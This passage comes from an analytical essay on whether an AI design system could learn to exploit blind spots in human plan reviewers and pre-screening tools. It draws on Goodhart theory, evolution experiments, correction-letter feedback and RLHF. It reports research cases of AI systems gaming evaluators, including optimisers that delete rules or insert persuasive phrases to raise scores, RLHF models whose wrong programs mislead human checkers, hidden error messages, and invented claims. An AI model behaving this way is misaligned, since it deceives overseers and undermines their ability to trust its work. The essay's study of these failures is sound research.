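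The share of the apparent gain that comes from error depends on how noisy the checker is. If the error had twice the standard deviation of the quality, it would account for 80% of the gain. But with normally distributed errors, more candidates still mean better designs. When error and quality have equal standard deviations, the top-scoring design of 100 has a true quality about 1.77 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.09 for the top-scoring design of ten. A firm that took the score at face value would overestimate the design's quality, but it would still be right to choose the design with the highest score.

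This can change if the checker occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, from heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They consider designs whose score exceeds some threshold, then raise the threshold without limit. If the error is independent of quality and light-tailed enough, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected designs also rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, very high scores almost always result from a huge error, so the average quality of the selected designs falls back to the average for all designs.

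As a crude example, suppose one design in 1,000 happens to benefit from a gap in the checker's method that adds 10 points to its score. With ten candidates, the chance of including such a design is only 1%, and the winner's average quality is about 1.1. With 100 candidates, average quality rises to about 1.6. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance of including at least one such design, in which case one wins, and average quality falls to about 1.0, slightly lower than with ten.

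Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are programs trained to predict how people will rate an answer, and found their scores consistent with light tails. This is somewhat reassuring for people who use such programs, but it is weak evidence about engineers reading drawings. They also warn that error and quality are probably not independent in practice, and that light tails alone do not guarantee a gain. In one of their examples, errors are large for middling designs and absent for very good and very bad ones, so the highest scores all go to middling designs.

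In buildings, dependence between error and quality is likely to matter a great deal. Choosing the design with the best score favours a hidden flaw when the decision that causes the flaw also improves something visible. Without that link, a weak joint that the checker never examines has no effect on the score, so selection does not favour it. In the brick wall, thicker insulation saves more heat but leaves the joists wetter. A firm that picks the most efficient of ten designs will therefore tend to pick the one whose joists rot fastest, and choosing among 100 will probably make the problem worse.

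There is a limit to how far best-of-n can change the designs that win. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each winning design, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier the selection has made it, then average over the winners. They prove that

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

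This comes to 1.40 for ten candidates, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000. The expression can be far higher than the true divergence, although earlier papers treated it as exact. With only two possible designs, equally likely, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the expression keeps growing as candidates are added. If a firm submits new designs until one passes, the divergence is log(1/w), where w is the chance that a single design passes. In the invented city, this divergence is 0.42, however many tries the firm needs.

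Best-of-n selection can make any kind of design at most n times as likely as it was before selection, because a design has to be among the n candidates to win. If one layout in 10,000 has a joint that will collapse, and the firm chooses among ten layouts, then at most one winner in 1,000 has such a joint.

Neither limit restricts how much of the change is error or how bad the errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this with a scorer that wrongly rewards one of three equally worthless outputs. A small shift towards that output, with a divergence of 0.013, produces more overrating than a much larger shift away from it, with a divergence of 0.280. In another calculation, with five possible outputs, if the scorer overrates rare outputs, best-of-n first raises the true average from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as the number of candidates grows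 to 4,096. If the scorer overrates an output that was already common, selection lowers the true average from the start.

### Selection without a model of the judge

These calculations do not require the designer to represent the reviewer. Wahi makes the same point about language models, where keeping whatever scores well can be enough to favour a scorer's mistakes. Biologists have shown something similar with real observers, using prey that could not model anyone.

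In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey* (Bond and Kamil, 2002), four captive blue jays hunted for digital moths on computer screens. Each moth was a small grey triangle on a speckled background, and a string of 117 bytes determined its wing pattern. A jay that pecked a moth got a food pellet. Half the screens had no moth, and a jay that saw none could peck a green circle to move on.

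Each generation had 200 moths, and each moth appeared once, to one jay. At the end of the day a program bred the next 200. An overlooked moth was 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average moth that a jay found, and among the found moths, those that took longer to find had a slight advantage. The program combined the parents' bytes and flipped a few bits at random. Neither the moths' bytes nor the breeding rule contained any description of how jays see.

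Bond and Kamil ran this three times from the same starting population, for 100 generations each time. The moths' average crypticity, an index of how closely their shades matched the background, rose from 0.47 to 0.60. Some of that rise might have happened without the jays, so they also bred 200 lines in which every moth had the same chance of reproducing. Crypticity drifted upwards in those lines too, because the starting moths happened to be slightly easier to see than the moths random breeding tends to produce. But all three hunted lines ended up significantly better hidden than the randomly bred ones.

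A second set of 200 control lines replaced the jays with a formula for how easily an average jay finds a moth with a given degree of camouflage. These moths became even better hidden than the ones that real jays had hunted, seemingly because jays look for whatever they have recently found. The jays were more likely to overlook a well-hidden moth if it looked unlike the last one they had caught, so unusual patterns persisted without matching the background especially well. The variety of wing patterns in the hunted lines roughly doubled. If plan reviewers also look for the mistakes they usually find, they can miss a flaw because it is unusual as well as because it is hard to see.

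In *CamoEvo* (Hancock and Troscianko, 2022), human volunteers from the University of Exeter searched for patterned triangles on photographs of scrub, leaf litter and spring vegetation, with up to 15 seconds to click on each one. Each population had 24 triangles. After each round, the software deleted the two-thirds that the volunteer had found fastest and bred replacements from the rest. Each generation took only a minute or two. Over 15 generations, the triangles took significantly longer to find on all three backgrounds, though the improvement was slower on vegetation. The volunteers presumably got better at the task with practice, which makes the result more impressive.

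A later study with the same software, Briolat, Hancock and Troscianko's *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns under selection* (2024), had more mixed results. Twelve volunteers searched for four targets at a time over 16 generations, and the study compared the results with populations that the software bred at random. For half the volunteers, the targets began with colours close to those of the gravel behind them. These targets became harder to find and matched the gravel's colour and brightness better than the randomly bred ones did. For the other half, the targets could begin with almost any colour. Some of these populations became better hidden and others more conspicuous, and overall they did no better than chance. Briolat and colleagues think the volunteers learned faster than the targets improved.

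So selection by human eyes works quickly when the candidates are already nearly invisible, and may not work at all when they are easy to see. In plan review, a few rounds of refusals would be unlikely to turn a crude designer's glaring mistakes into subtle ones. A competent designer is more of a problem, because its drawings would look right almost everywhere and its remaining flaws would start out much closer to what a reviewer cannot see.

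The best-known example from AI research is a simulated robot hand that OpenAI described in 2017. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the ones in which the hand seemed to grasp a ball better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The software controlling the hand had no concept of a viewer, but the training process included a separate program that learned to predict which clips people would prefer. The system therefore contained a model of people, though not in the part that moved the hand, so the moths are better evidence that selection doesn't need such a model.

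### A few rounds against a hundred generations

A building project goes through far fewer than 100 generations. Seattle's houses average about 3.7 rounds of plan review, and even the CamoEvo experiments ran for only 15 generations. A single round of review may well select more harshly than the jays did. In the example with well-hidden flaws, a hidden flaw is 25 times as likely to pass as a visible one, while a moth the jays overlooked was only 2.5 times as likely to breed as one they detected. But the moths that bred produced new moths, some of them better hidden than any before, whereas within one project the reviewer can only choose among designs that the designer would have produced anyway.

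Camouflage can build up only if something carries over from one project to the next. A firm's library of approved details might do this. If the insulated brick wall passes once, the firm has good reason to reuse it, and to vary it slightly when a client wants something cheaper. Because the firm drops the walls that reviewers object to, the walls that remain can include ones that rot out of sight. *NOVA* (2026) describes a similar process in theoretical terms for AI systems that learn from their own accepted results. Once a checker accepts an invalid result, that result can shape what the system generates next, so the error recurs. Updating the designer itself on approvals would carry flaws over more directly.

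The moths also differ from the designs because a moth could improve its chances of breeding only by being harder to find, whereas a design can win approval by being sound. When sound designs are easy to find, as in the invented city with a new design after each refusal, they win most of the approvals and repeated review does not favour hidden flaws. The comparison with moths holds best for flaws that the designer cannot remove, such as those caused by physics or facts about people that its makers left out.

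The jays also got quicker feedback than plan reviewers do. A jay got a pellet as soon as it found a moth, and the birds became more accurate from one run of the experiment to the next. A reviewer who approves the brick wall will hear nothing about the joists for years, if ever, so reviewers have much less chance to learn to spot a flaw that has started to spread.

The table suggests that four tries per project, about the Seattle average, would leave roughly 4% to 13% of approved projects flawed, compared with 4.5% after one try. The top of that range is probably too high, because it treats every round as a new chance for the flaw to get through. Some rounds instead give reviewers a second chance to catch it, as when the structural team misses the joists but returns the drawings over a missing dimension. In the invented city, requiring every design to pass two independent readings would cut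 the flawed share to about 0.5%, since a flaw would have to escape twice. Repeated review favours hidden flaws when one mistaken approval is enough, as it is for a firm that can withdraw a refused design and file a variant with another reviewer.

A real reviewer also has to explain a refusal in writing, which the invented one never does. If the objection is to the wall, the firm can then either correct the wall or change whatever drew attention to it.

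## What correction comments and pre-screening tools tell the designer

When a reviewer returns the apartment drawings because of the insulated wall, the applicant gets a refusal and a letter of comments. The letter contains far more information than the refusal, including some about the reviewer.

Information theory measures the content of a verdict in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a city approves a share p of submissions, a verdict carries on average

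H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At Denver's first-round acceptance rate of 38%, that comes to 0.96 bits. At the 80% the city hopes to reach, it would be 0.72 bits, because an approval would be less of a surprise. The average can never exceed one bit, so even 22 separate verdicts on a Seattle house would carry at most about 22 bits between them.

A single correction letter could carry that much information. During its trial of the pre-screening tool CivCheck, Seattle recorded how often sampled applications failed each of 48 zoning and structural checks. Smoke alarms were wrong in 44% of the applications, and 75% had a problem with how much of the lot the building covered. If failures were independent, a list of the checks an application had failed would carry about 25 bits. The true figure is probably lower, since errors tend to occur together and the samples were small. But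 a real letter also gives the location on the drawing, the size of the error and often the reason for the objection.

The kind of information in a comment matters more than the amount. Suppose a reviewer asks for a bedroom window that opens at least 20 inches wide. The applicant can pass that to the designer as a dimension, and the designer learns nothing about people. Suppose the reviewer also asks the applicant to replace an unfamiliar wall with a standard one or attach a manufacturer's drawing. The applicant learns from this that reviewers question unfamiliar walls and that a manufacturer's drawing may satisfy them. The reviewer has not thought of damp joists, so the applicant can win approval by attaching the drawing even though the joists will still rot.

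Detailed comments can also greatly speed up learning. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that has to find a hidden sequence of correct steps. Suppose, for example, that a design consists of ten choices with five options each, and only one combination is acceptable. If the reviewer only passes or fails each design, the learner may have to try nearly all 5^10 (about ten million) combinations. If the reviewer identifies the first wrong choice each time, the learner can settle the choices one by one, with at most 40 rejections. If the reviewer also gives the right option, the learner needs at most ten. In general, with L choices and S options for each, the difficulty grows in proportion to S^L for pass-or-fail verdicts, S × L for located errors and L for corrections.

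Real buildings have many acceptable combinations, so the gap is smaller in practice. The proof also assumes that comments are unbiased, roughly meaning that they don't consistently favour a wrong answer over the right one. A reviewer with a fixed habit breaks that assumption, and the designer may then learn the habit as quickly as it would have learned the rule.

The firm doesn't have to retrain the designer, either. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) left a language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged and had a model rewrite the system's instructions after reading written feedback, such as error messages. Across six tasks, this did 6% better on average than a standard method of training on scores, with up to 35 times fewer trials. A firm could likewise leave its designer's weights unchanged and build up a page of instructions from old comment letters.

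*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) lists lost information among the drawbacks of reducing comments to a score. Most AI developers want all the information they can get, but for those who want the designer kept ignorant of people, that loss is closer to a safeguard.

### Code and habit in one rule

The designer cannot check a rejection against the building code because it does not have the code. It can learn only which designs are approved, and approval depends on both the code and the person applying it.

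Suppose the code requires a bedroom escape window to open at least 20 inches wide. Reviewer A dislikes narrow windows and rejects any on the street side that open less than 24 inches. Reviewer B applies the code correctly on the street side. Neither reviewer measures the windows facing the courtyard.

| Window | Under the code | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 18 inches | Too narrow | Returns it | Returns it |
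| Street, 22 inches | Acceptable | Returns it | Approves it |
| Street, 26 inches | Acceptable | Approves it | Approves it |
| Courtyard, 18 inches | Too narrow | Approves it | Approves it |
| Courtyard, 22 inches | Acceptable | Approves it | Approves it |

A designer that sees only A's verdicts will learn that street windows must open about 24 inches and that courtyard windows can be any size. It has no reason to think the first rule is law and the second an oversight. Small windows lose less heat, so it will shrink the courtyard windows until people can't climb out of them.

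More verdicts from A would not help. For any one kind of design, let v be 1 if it violates the code and 0 if it does not. Let m be the chance that the reviewer misses a violation, and f the chance that the reviewer objects to a compliant design. Then

P(rejected) = v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f.

Suppose a less consistent reviewer rejects one in ten designs with 18-inch courtyard windows. Either the windows are legal and the reviewer objects needlessly 10% of the time, or they are illegal and the reviewer misses them 90% of the time. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, however many the designer collects. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two causes always act together, so the data cannot show which is responsible.

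Other data could separate them, but ordinary plan review doesn't give the designer any of it. Sending the same drawings to B would show that A's 24 inches is a personal preference, but A and B agree about the courtyard, so their shared oversight would look like a rule. The applicant could also file two sets of drawings for the same building, with the window widths labelled in only one. If the verdicts differed, the cause could not be the building, though it might be a rule about drawings. If the city raised the minimum to 22 inches and A still insisted on 24, A's limit would evidently not come from the code. To reveal the oversight about the courtyard, somebody has to try to climb through a window, or measure it and compare it with the code.

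Correction letters expose a reviewer's excessive demands more readily than their oversights. If A cites a code section when returning the 22-inch window, the applicant can look it up, find that the minimum is 20 inches and contest the comment. But a reviewer won't comment on a window they didn't measure. Over many projects, an applicant may still notice that no letter ever mentions the courtyard.

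A working AI system has treated a mistaken verdict as a rule in this way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes software that checked contracts while a second program, the optimiser, rewrote its instructions to improve its score. An error in importing the human reviewers' decisions had marked some violations as compliant. When the software correctly flagged a contract for missing tax clauses, the scoring counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the score but made the software worse at checking contracts.

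### Feedback on results and on process

In 2021, Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed which kinds of feedback give a system information about people. Shah suggested that feedback on results can be fairly independent of humans, but that feedback on how the system reached them is different, because there seems to be no correct way to judge a process without drawing on human ways of thinking. Garrabrant tentatively agreed.

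Shah guessed that feedback on process might give a system that does physics ten times as much information about people, but give one that does sales or marketing perhaps 1% more, because that work is already full of such information. Shah said the number ten was made up, so it only illustrates the direction of the effect. Shah also thought the task matters more than the source of the feedback, which is somewhat encouraging for a designer whose task is mostly physics.

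Loading a beam until it breaks gives feedback on a result, with no human judgement involved. A plan reviewer's verdict is also about a result, the drawings, but it comes from a person, so it carries a little information about people. Reviewers' letters usually address both the design ("This window is too narrow") and the reasoning behind it ("show how you accounted for moisture in this wall").

The second comment is the one that might catch a mistake in the joists. Requests for missing calculations can catch errors that nobody would see in the drawings, but they also reveal the most about how reviewers think. An applicant who withholds them keeps the designer ignorant of the reviewers but also deprives it of some of the best engineering advice in the letter.

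### Systems that revise their work to please a judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a language model edited 23 college application essays five times each, guided by scores and written advice from a second copy of the same model. People with humanities backgrounds then graded the essays by the same criteria, without seeing the earlier versions.

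With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell at the last revision. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both. A copy of the judge that was given one essay at a time, without the history, produced scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge were given different amounts of the history. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, whose later essays did improve.

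These models are old, and the author and judge used the same model, so they shared its mistakes. A surrogate reviewer built on the same model as the designer might also share the designer's mistakes, whereas a human reviewer does not share them in that way.

Wahi reports a more recent case from the same contract work, in which a judge decided whether the software's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser had data on which cases failed, but no information about the judge's preference for certain phrases. It changed the instructions so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of those phrases. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the software found defects no more accurately than before, so the gain came from what this report calls persuasion. On Wahi's largest set, which had 100 cases, another round of revisions raised the pass rate by 11.1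 points on the cases available to the optimiser and by 10.5 points on those withheld from it. The similar gains rule out simple memorisation, but they don't rule out persuasion, because the same kind of judge scored both groups.

Wrong comments can also damage correct work. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, gave six language models programming problems and, after each attempt, the result of one failed test. They had swapped the expected answers of two tests, so some of the feedback was wrong. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after revising than before. For most of them, the largest drop came at the first revision.

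The models seldom wrote a special case just to pass the false test. More often they reinterpreted the problem as if they had misread it and solved a different one, which accounted for 40 to 70% of the errors in most models. They had the full problem statement throughout, while a designer without the building code has less to check a reviewer's mistaken comment against.

Practice with false feedback helped. Without it, one small model's success rate fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight rounds. After training on examples with swapped answers, the rate rose by 2.8 points to 50.5%. However, the trained model did slightly worse on a separate set of problems, apparently because it had become more reluctant to accept corrections. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that models trained on written critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques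 are wrong.

### Software that stands in for the reviewer

Pre-screening tools let the designer learn faster because it doesn't have to wait a month for every correction letter. CivCheck, for example, uses AI to extract information from drawings and forms, then applies fixed rules to it.

The headline figures from Seattle's trial are 87% accuracy for completeness and 92% for compliance with the code. For the completeness figure, staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejection across 29 applications. CivCheck's makers had not set it up to look for 35 of those. It found 48 of the other 55, or 87%, which is 53% of the full 90. The 92% is the rate of agreement with reviewers described earlier, and the tool missed roughly 1.4 corrections per application.

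The City of Seattle concluded that a tool's coverage, the share of staff's corrections it can detect, matters as much as its accuracy. An applicant avoids a round of review only if the tool catches everything that would have caused it. The trial covered 67 compliance checks, while the city's building codes contain thousands of requirements. The city estimated that these checks would cut the median plan review from 161 days to 146, and that removing a whole round would cut it to 117.

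Low coverage frustrates applicants and limits how much a designer could learn from the tool. Many of the 67 checks concern dimensions such as stair width and ceiling height, which reveal little about people. The completeness checks cover things like signatures, font sizes and missing forms, which the applicant can deal with without involving the designer. Seattle recommended starting with completeness, so a designer would learn little from its next trial.

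During the trial, however, CivCheck's staff adjusted the compliance checks to match "reviewers' interpretations", and agreement improved. Where those interpretations differ from the code, the adjustment moves the tool towards the reviewers.

Denver states its goal more explicitly. The city has a five-year, $4.6 million contract for CivCheck. Robert Peek, who directs development systems performance at the Denver Permitting Office, told Colorado Politics that results in other places included "99% alignment with reviewer expectations". Peek named no study, and Seattle, which uses such tools, measured 92% on compliance. The 99% may refer to simpler checks. Agreement can also be high because few items need correction. If only one item in 100 does, a tool that passes everything agrees with the reviewer 99% of the time.

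If the figure is right and means what it appears to mean, it is good news for an applicant with a missing form. For the designer's makers, who want to keep it ignorant of people, it means that anyone with an account can consult a model of people that predicts reviewers' expectations almost perfectly.

Honolulu launched the tool in December 2025, and Denver began using it in April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits* (2026). Toronto has a voluntary trial for small residential buildings. The City of Toronto explains that each result is labelled "likely compliant", "needs attention" or "not compliant". The applicant can upload a corrected file for another check or explain why a requirement does not apply. City staff still review every application in full.

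### Thousands of runs

A thousand rounds of plan review would take 83 years at a month each, while the AutoCodes software, which takes about a minute per check, could run a thousand checks in about 17 hours.

Suppose a window's minimum opening is somewhere between 0 and 64 inches, and the tool returns only a pass or fail to the designer. Each run can halve the range, so ten runs will find the minimum to within a sixteenth of an inch. The same search would take most of a year with a human reviewer. The search does no harm if the answer is the 20 inches in the code, which the applicant could have given the designer.

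But a long search also finds the tool's mistakes. Say one variant in 1,000 of the insulated wall passes because of a gap in the checks. The chance of finding such a variant is 0.4% over four rounds and more than 99% over 5,000 runs. A tired reviewer might pass a wall on Friday that they refused on Monday, but fixed rules should give the same answer for the same data. To get a different one, the designer has to vary the wall, and it is good at generating variants.

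Seattle's 92% comes from applications that people prepared without the tool. It does not predict how the tool would perform on designs that a machine had altered until they passed, because altering designs this way selects for cases where the tool is wrong. Even on ordinary work, agreement can drop outside the cases used for tuning. Wahi adjusted an AI judge of software quality until it gave exactly the reference score on 80% of a 15-item sample, but it did so on only 52% of the full set of 54. Seattle's tool was also adjusted during its trial.

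The city's reviewer still checks whatever passes CivCheck, but how much that helps depends on whether the designer has found a mistake the reviewer also makes. Seattle's reviewers complained that CivCheck failed to recognise text in images, and a person who reads the text will catch a design that passed for that reason. Other mistakes may come from the reviewers themselves. If no reviewer measures courtyard windows and the tool's makers adjust it to match the reviewers, a narrow courtyard window will pass both checks.

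In the invented city from the previous section, a second independent reading cut the flawed share of approved designs from 4.5% to about 0.5%. If the tool does the first reading and misses exactly the flaws that the reviewer misses, the share stays at about 4.5%. Real tools fall somewhere in between. A tool that agrees more often with reviewers is more useful to applicants, but the human check also tends to be less independent of it.

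One Seattle reviewer said that handing minor corrections to the pre-screening tool left more time for complicated questions. Other staff worried that reviewers might look only at the items on the list. Denver's reviewers may have little time to spare. The city's planning department had recently lost 19 workers, including at least three plan review specialists, according to Denverite's *Denver hopes $4.6M for artificial intelligence will speed up development* (2026). The mayor's office said the software would cause no further layoffs.

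Price may limit the number of runs. In other cities, the cost of pre-screening often depends partly on how many times applicants use it, and Seattle has considered paying for an applicant's first several uses and charging for the rest. A few dollars a run would not bother someone fixing a missing form, but 5,000 runs would cost thousands. A firm could avoid the charge by building its own surrogate to predict reviewers, using correction letters it had kept from enough projects. Seattle's staff described years of correction letters as an underused source of data on what causes repeated reviews.

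Denver's contract bars the vendor from training on the data it collects, Denverite reports. An applicant could still save the results of each run and build up a set of designs labelled pass or fail to train the designer on.

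## Training the designer on approvals, and choosing between versions of it

A firm can use a set of designs labelled pass or fail to change the designer's weights, which affects every later project as well as the current one. Developers of language models routinely train on human verdicts in this way, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

For plan review, the firm would first store each submission with its verdict, say 1 for approved and 0 for returned. It would then fit a reward model to estimate how likely reviewers are to approve a submission. Next, the designer draws a batch of new designs, the reward model scores them, and for each design x the training software shifts the weights in proportion to

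(r(x) − b) ∇ log p(x),

where r(x) is the design's score, b is the average score in the batch, and ∇ log p(x) is the direction of change that makes the designer likelier to draw x again. Designs that score above average become more common and the rest become rarer. The cycle repeats, and the firm refits the reward model when new verdicts arrive.

The reward model is there because people give feedback slowly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software to play Atari games and move simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes the same project, reports that a simulated figure learned to backflip from about 900 bits of feedback, which took less than an hour of one person's time. At Denver's first-round acceptance rate, 900 bits would take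 about 940 verdicts, or roughly 43 houses at 22 verdicts each. Building design is surely harder to learn than a backflip, but a firm with a few hundred projects on file could at least make a start.

A firm can also skip the reward model and retrain the designer to imitate the designs that passed. This is slower because a real reviewer has to give every score.

### What the training rewards

A reward model fitted to plan review verdicts is the kind of human model that *Thoughts on Human Models* warns against. Even if the designer's makers have removed all information about people from its other training data, the firm still optimises the designer against a model of people thousands of times.

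More verdicts make the reward model better at predicting approval, but an approved design may still be unsound. Let f again be the chance that reviewers object to a sound design, and m the chance that they miss a flaw. A reward model that predicts approval perfectly scores a sound design 1 − f and a flawed one m. Training therefore makes the flaw more common if m is greater than 1 − f, meaning that reviewers approve flawed designs more often than sound ones.

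Suppose the firm retrains the designer after each batch to imitate whatever passed. Each round multiplies the odds of a flawed design by the ratio of the two approval rates, so after k rounds

odds = starting odds × (m / (1 − f))^k.

Say 5% of the designer's walls would rot the joists, and reviewers pass 90% of sound walls. If reviewers pass half of the rotting walls, five rounds of retraining on approvals cut their share from 5% to 0.3%. But if reviewers pass 95% of the rotting walls, perhaps because the thick insulation pleases the energy reviewer, the share rises to 8% after ten rounds, 44% after 50 and 92% after 100.

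Training the designer on approvals removes the flaws that reviewers usually catch, but it can also reinforce flaws that reviewers nearly always miss and that make a design look better. Resubmission, at worst, leaves the approved projects as flawed as the submitted ones, while training can make them much worse than anything the designer would have drawn at the start.

### An experiment with human evaluators

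In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong work harder to catch. They used small language models, now several generations old. One task was to answer a two-option question about a long story and argue for the answer. The other was to write a program that solved a given problem. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

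For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third, so they watched how people checked programs. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Problems had 34 tests on average, and the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest for its problem. This crude rule matched human verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the humans matched each other (0.63).

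Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each. They also hired ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each, and the students could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and were not told whether an output came from before or after the training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
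|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

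In the earlier arithmetic, half of all designs are good and nine in ten good ones win approval. On those assumptions, if the share of bad designs that win approval rises from 29.6% to 47.9%, as it did for programs, the share of approved designs that are good falls from 75% to 65%.

Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. The wrong programs also became more tangled, with fewer separate functions, and evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on running tests instead. In one example, only the trained model's program got through the evaluator's checks, although it passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%.

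When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. The rest of the training was much the same, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on these models.

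### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the code behind the experiment. For the question task, the software cut the stories so short that, by a language model's estimate, 86 to 89% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models' input did not include the story. The model being trained could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and it is unsurprising that it learned to give convincing answers instead.

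Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward. They used a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had stayed near 50%. When they gave the models only part of each story, as in the original run, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two cases.

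Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to read a long document. They also said many companies still shorten texts in training. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither choice.

The result for programs holds up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Checking programs is also more like plan review than checking essays about stories is, because the work is technical and the checker has time for only a few simple checks.

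A missing story is a bug that developers should fix in a chatbot, but gaps like this in the apartment designer are intentional. The designer cannot work out whether an elderly tenant could pull open a heavy door, just as the model could not answer questions about pages it had never read. If reviewers check the door, training on approvals will teach the designer to draw a usable one. Otherwise it has no way to learn this, and training will favour whatever door helps the rest of the design pass.

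### Evaluators who see only part of the result

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. Each outcome has a true value, G, and an apparent value, G_obs, the value an evaluator expects given what they can see. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average of G_obs. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Either error is zero if there is no excess.

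Lang and colleagues define two ways a trained system can go wrong compared with the truly best behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better and evaluators overestimate it more. In overjustification, evaluators underestimate it less, but its true value is lower because it gives up quality to make a good impression. They prove that if no behaviour both looks best and is truly best, training for appearance produces at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

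Suppose three in ten of the designer's joints are too weak, and it can either attach a strength calculation or leave it out. The reviewer scores a strong joint 1 and a weak one 0. With the calculation, the reviewer can tell which joints are weak, so the average score is 0.7. Without it, a reviewer who assumes that only one joint in ten is weak will score every joint 0.9, so training teaches the designer to leave the calculation out. A reviewer who instead assumes that half of undocumented joints are weak will score each one 0.5, and training teaches the designer to keep the calculation.

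Lang and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. It learned to hide them when the evaluator was not suspicious enough of an empty log, and the switch to hiding came exactly where the theory predicted. Overjustification in a building might mean adding bulky columns that a reviewer can check at a glance, when reinforcement inside the walls would work better. That wastes money and space but is much less serious than a weak joint.

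The proof describes where training ends up with unlimited comparisons but not how fast it gets there, and a real firm might stop long before then. The problem would also disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Plan reviewers may come close to this with an engineer they have dealt with for years, but they have little chance to learn how a designer behaves when it changes with every update.

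A missing calculation doesn't prove that training has gone wrong. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an assistant with exactly the person's goals can have reason to withhold information, for example from someone who makes more mistakes when given all of it.

### Results with newer models

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained newer models to act as prosecutors in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. Another language model played the juror. Apart from a small formatting bonus, the prosecutor was rewarded only for how far it moved the juror's belief towards conviction. With an initially sceptical juror, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. Invented claims rose from about one per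 trial to more than six after 100 training steps.

Logical argument and other sound methods also swayed the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from making things up. The trained models became worse at recognising false claims they had made up, even when the researchers asked them outside the role of prosecutor. Training can evidently make a system better at misleading a judge and less able to tell that it is doing so. Because the juror was software, the experiment does not show that people would have believed the claims.

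*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a related point. Checking the source is the only way to tell whether an answer is sourced or just looks sourced, and developers who collect human preferences tend to skip this expensive step. Arconic's customers were in much the same position when they had a certificate for a different panel.

### Which findings need human text

The main limit on this evidence is that all the language models in these experiments had learned from large amounts of human text before anyone trained them on approval, and the apartment designer has not.

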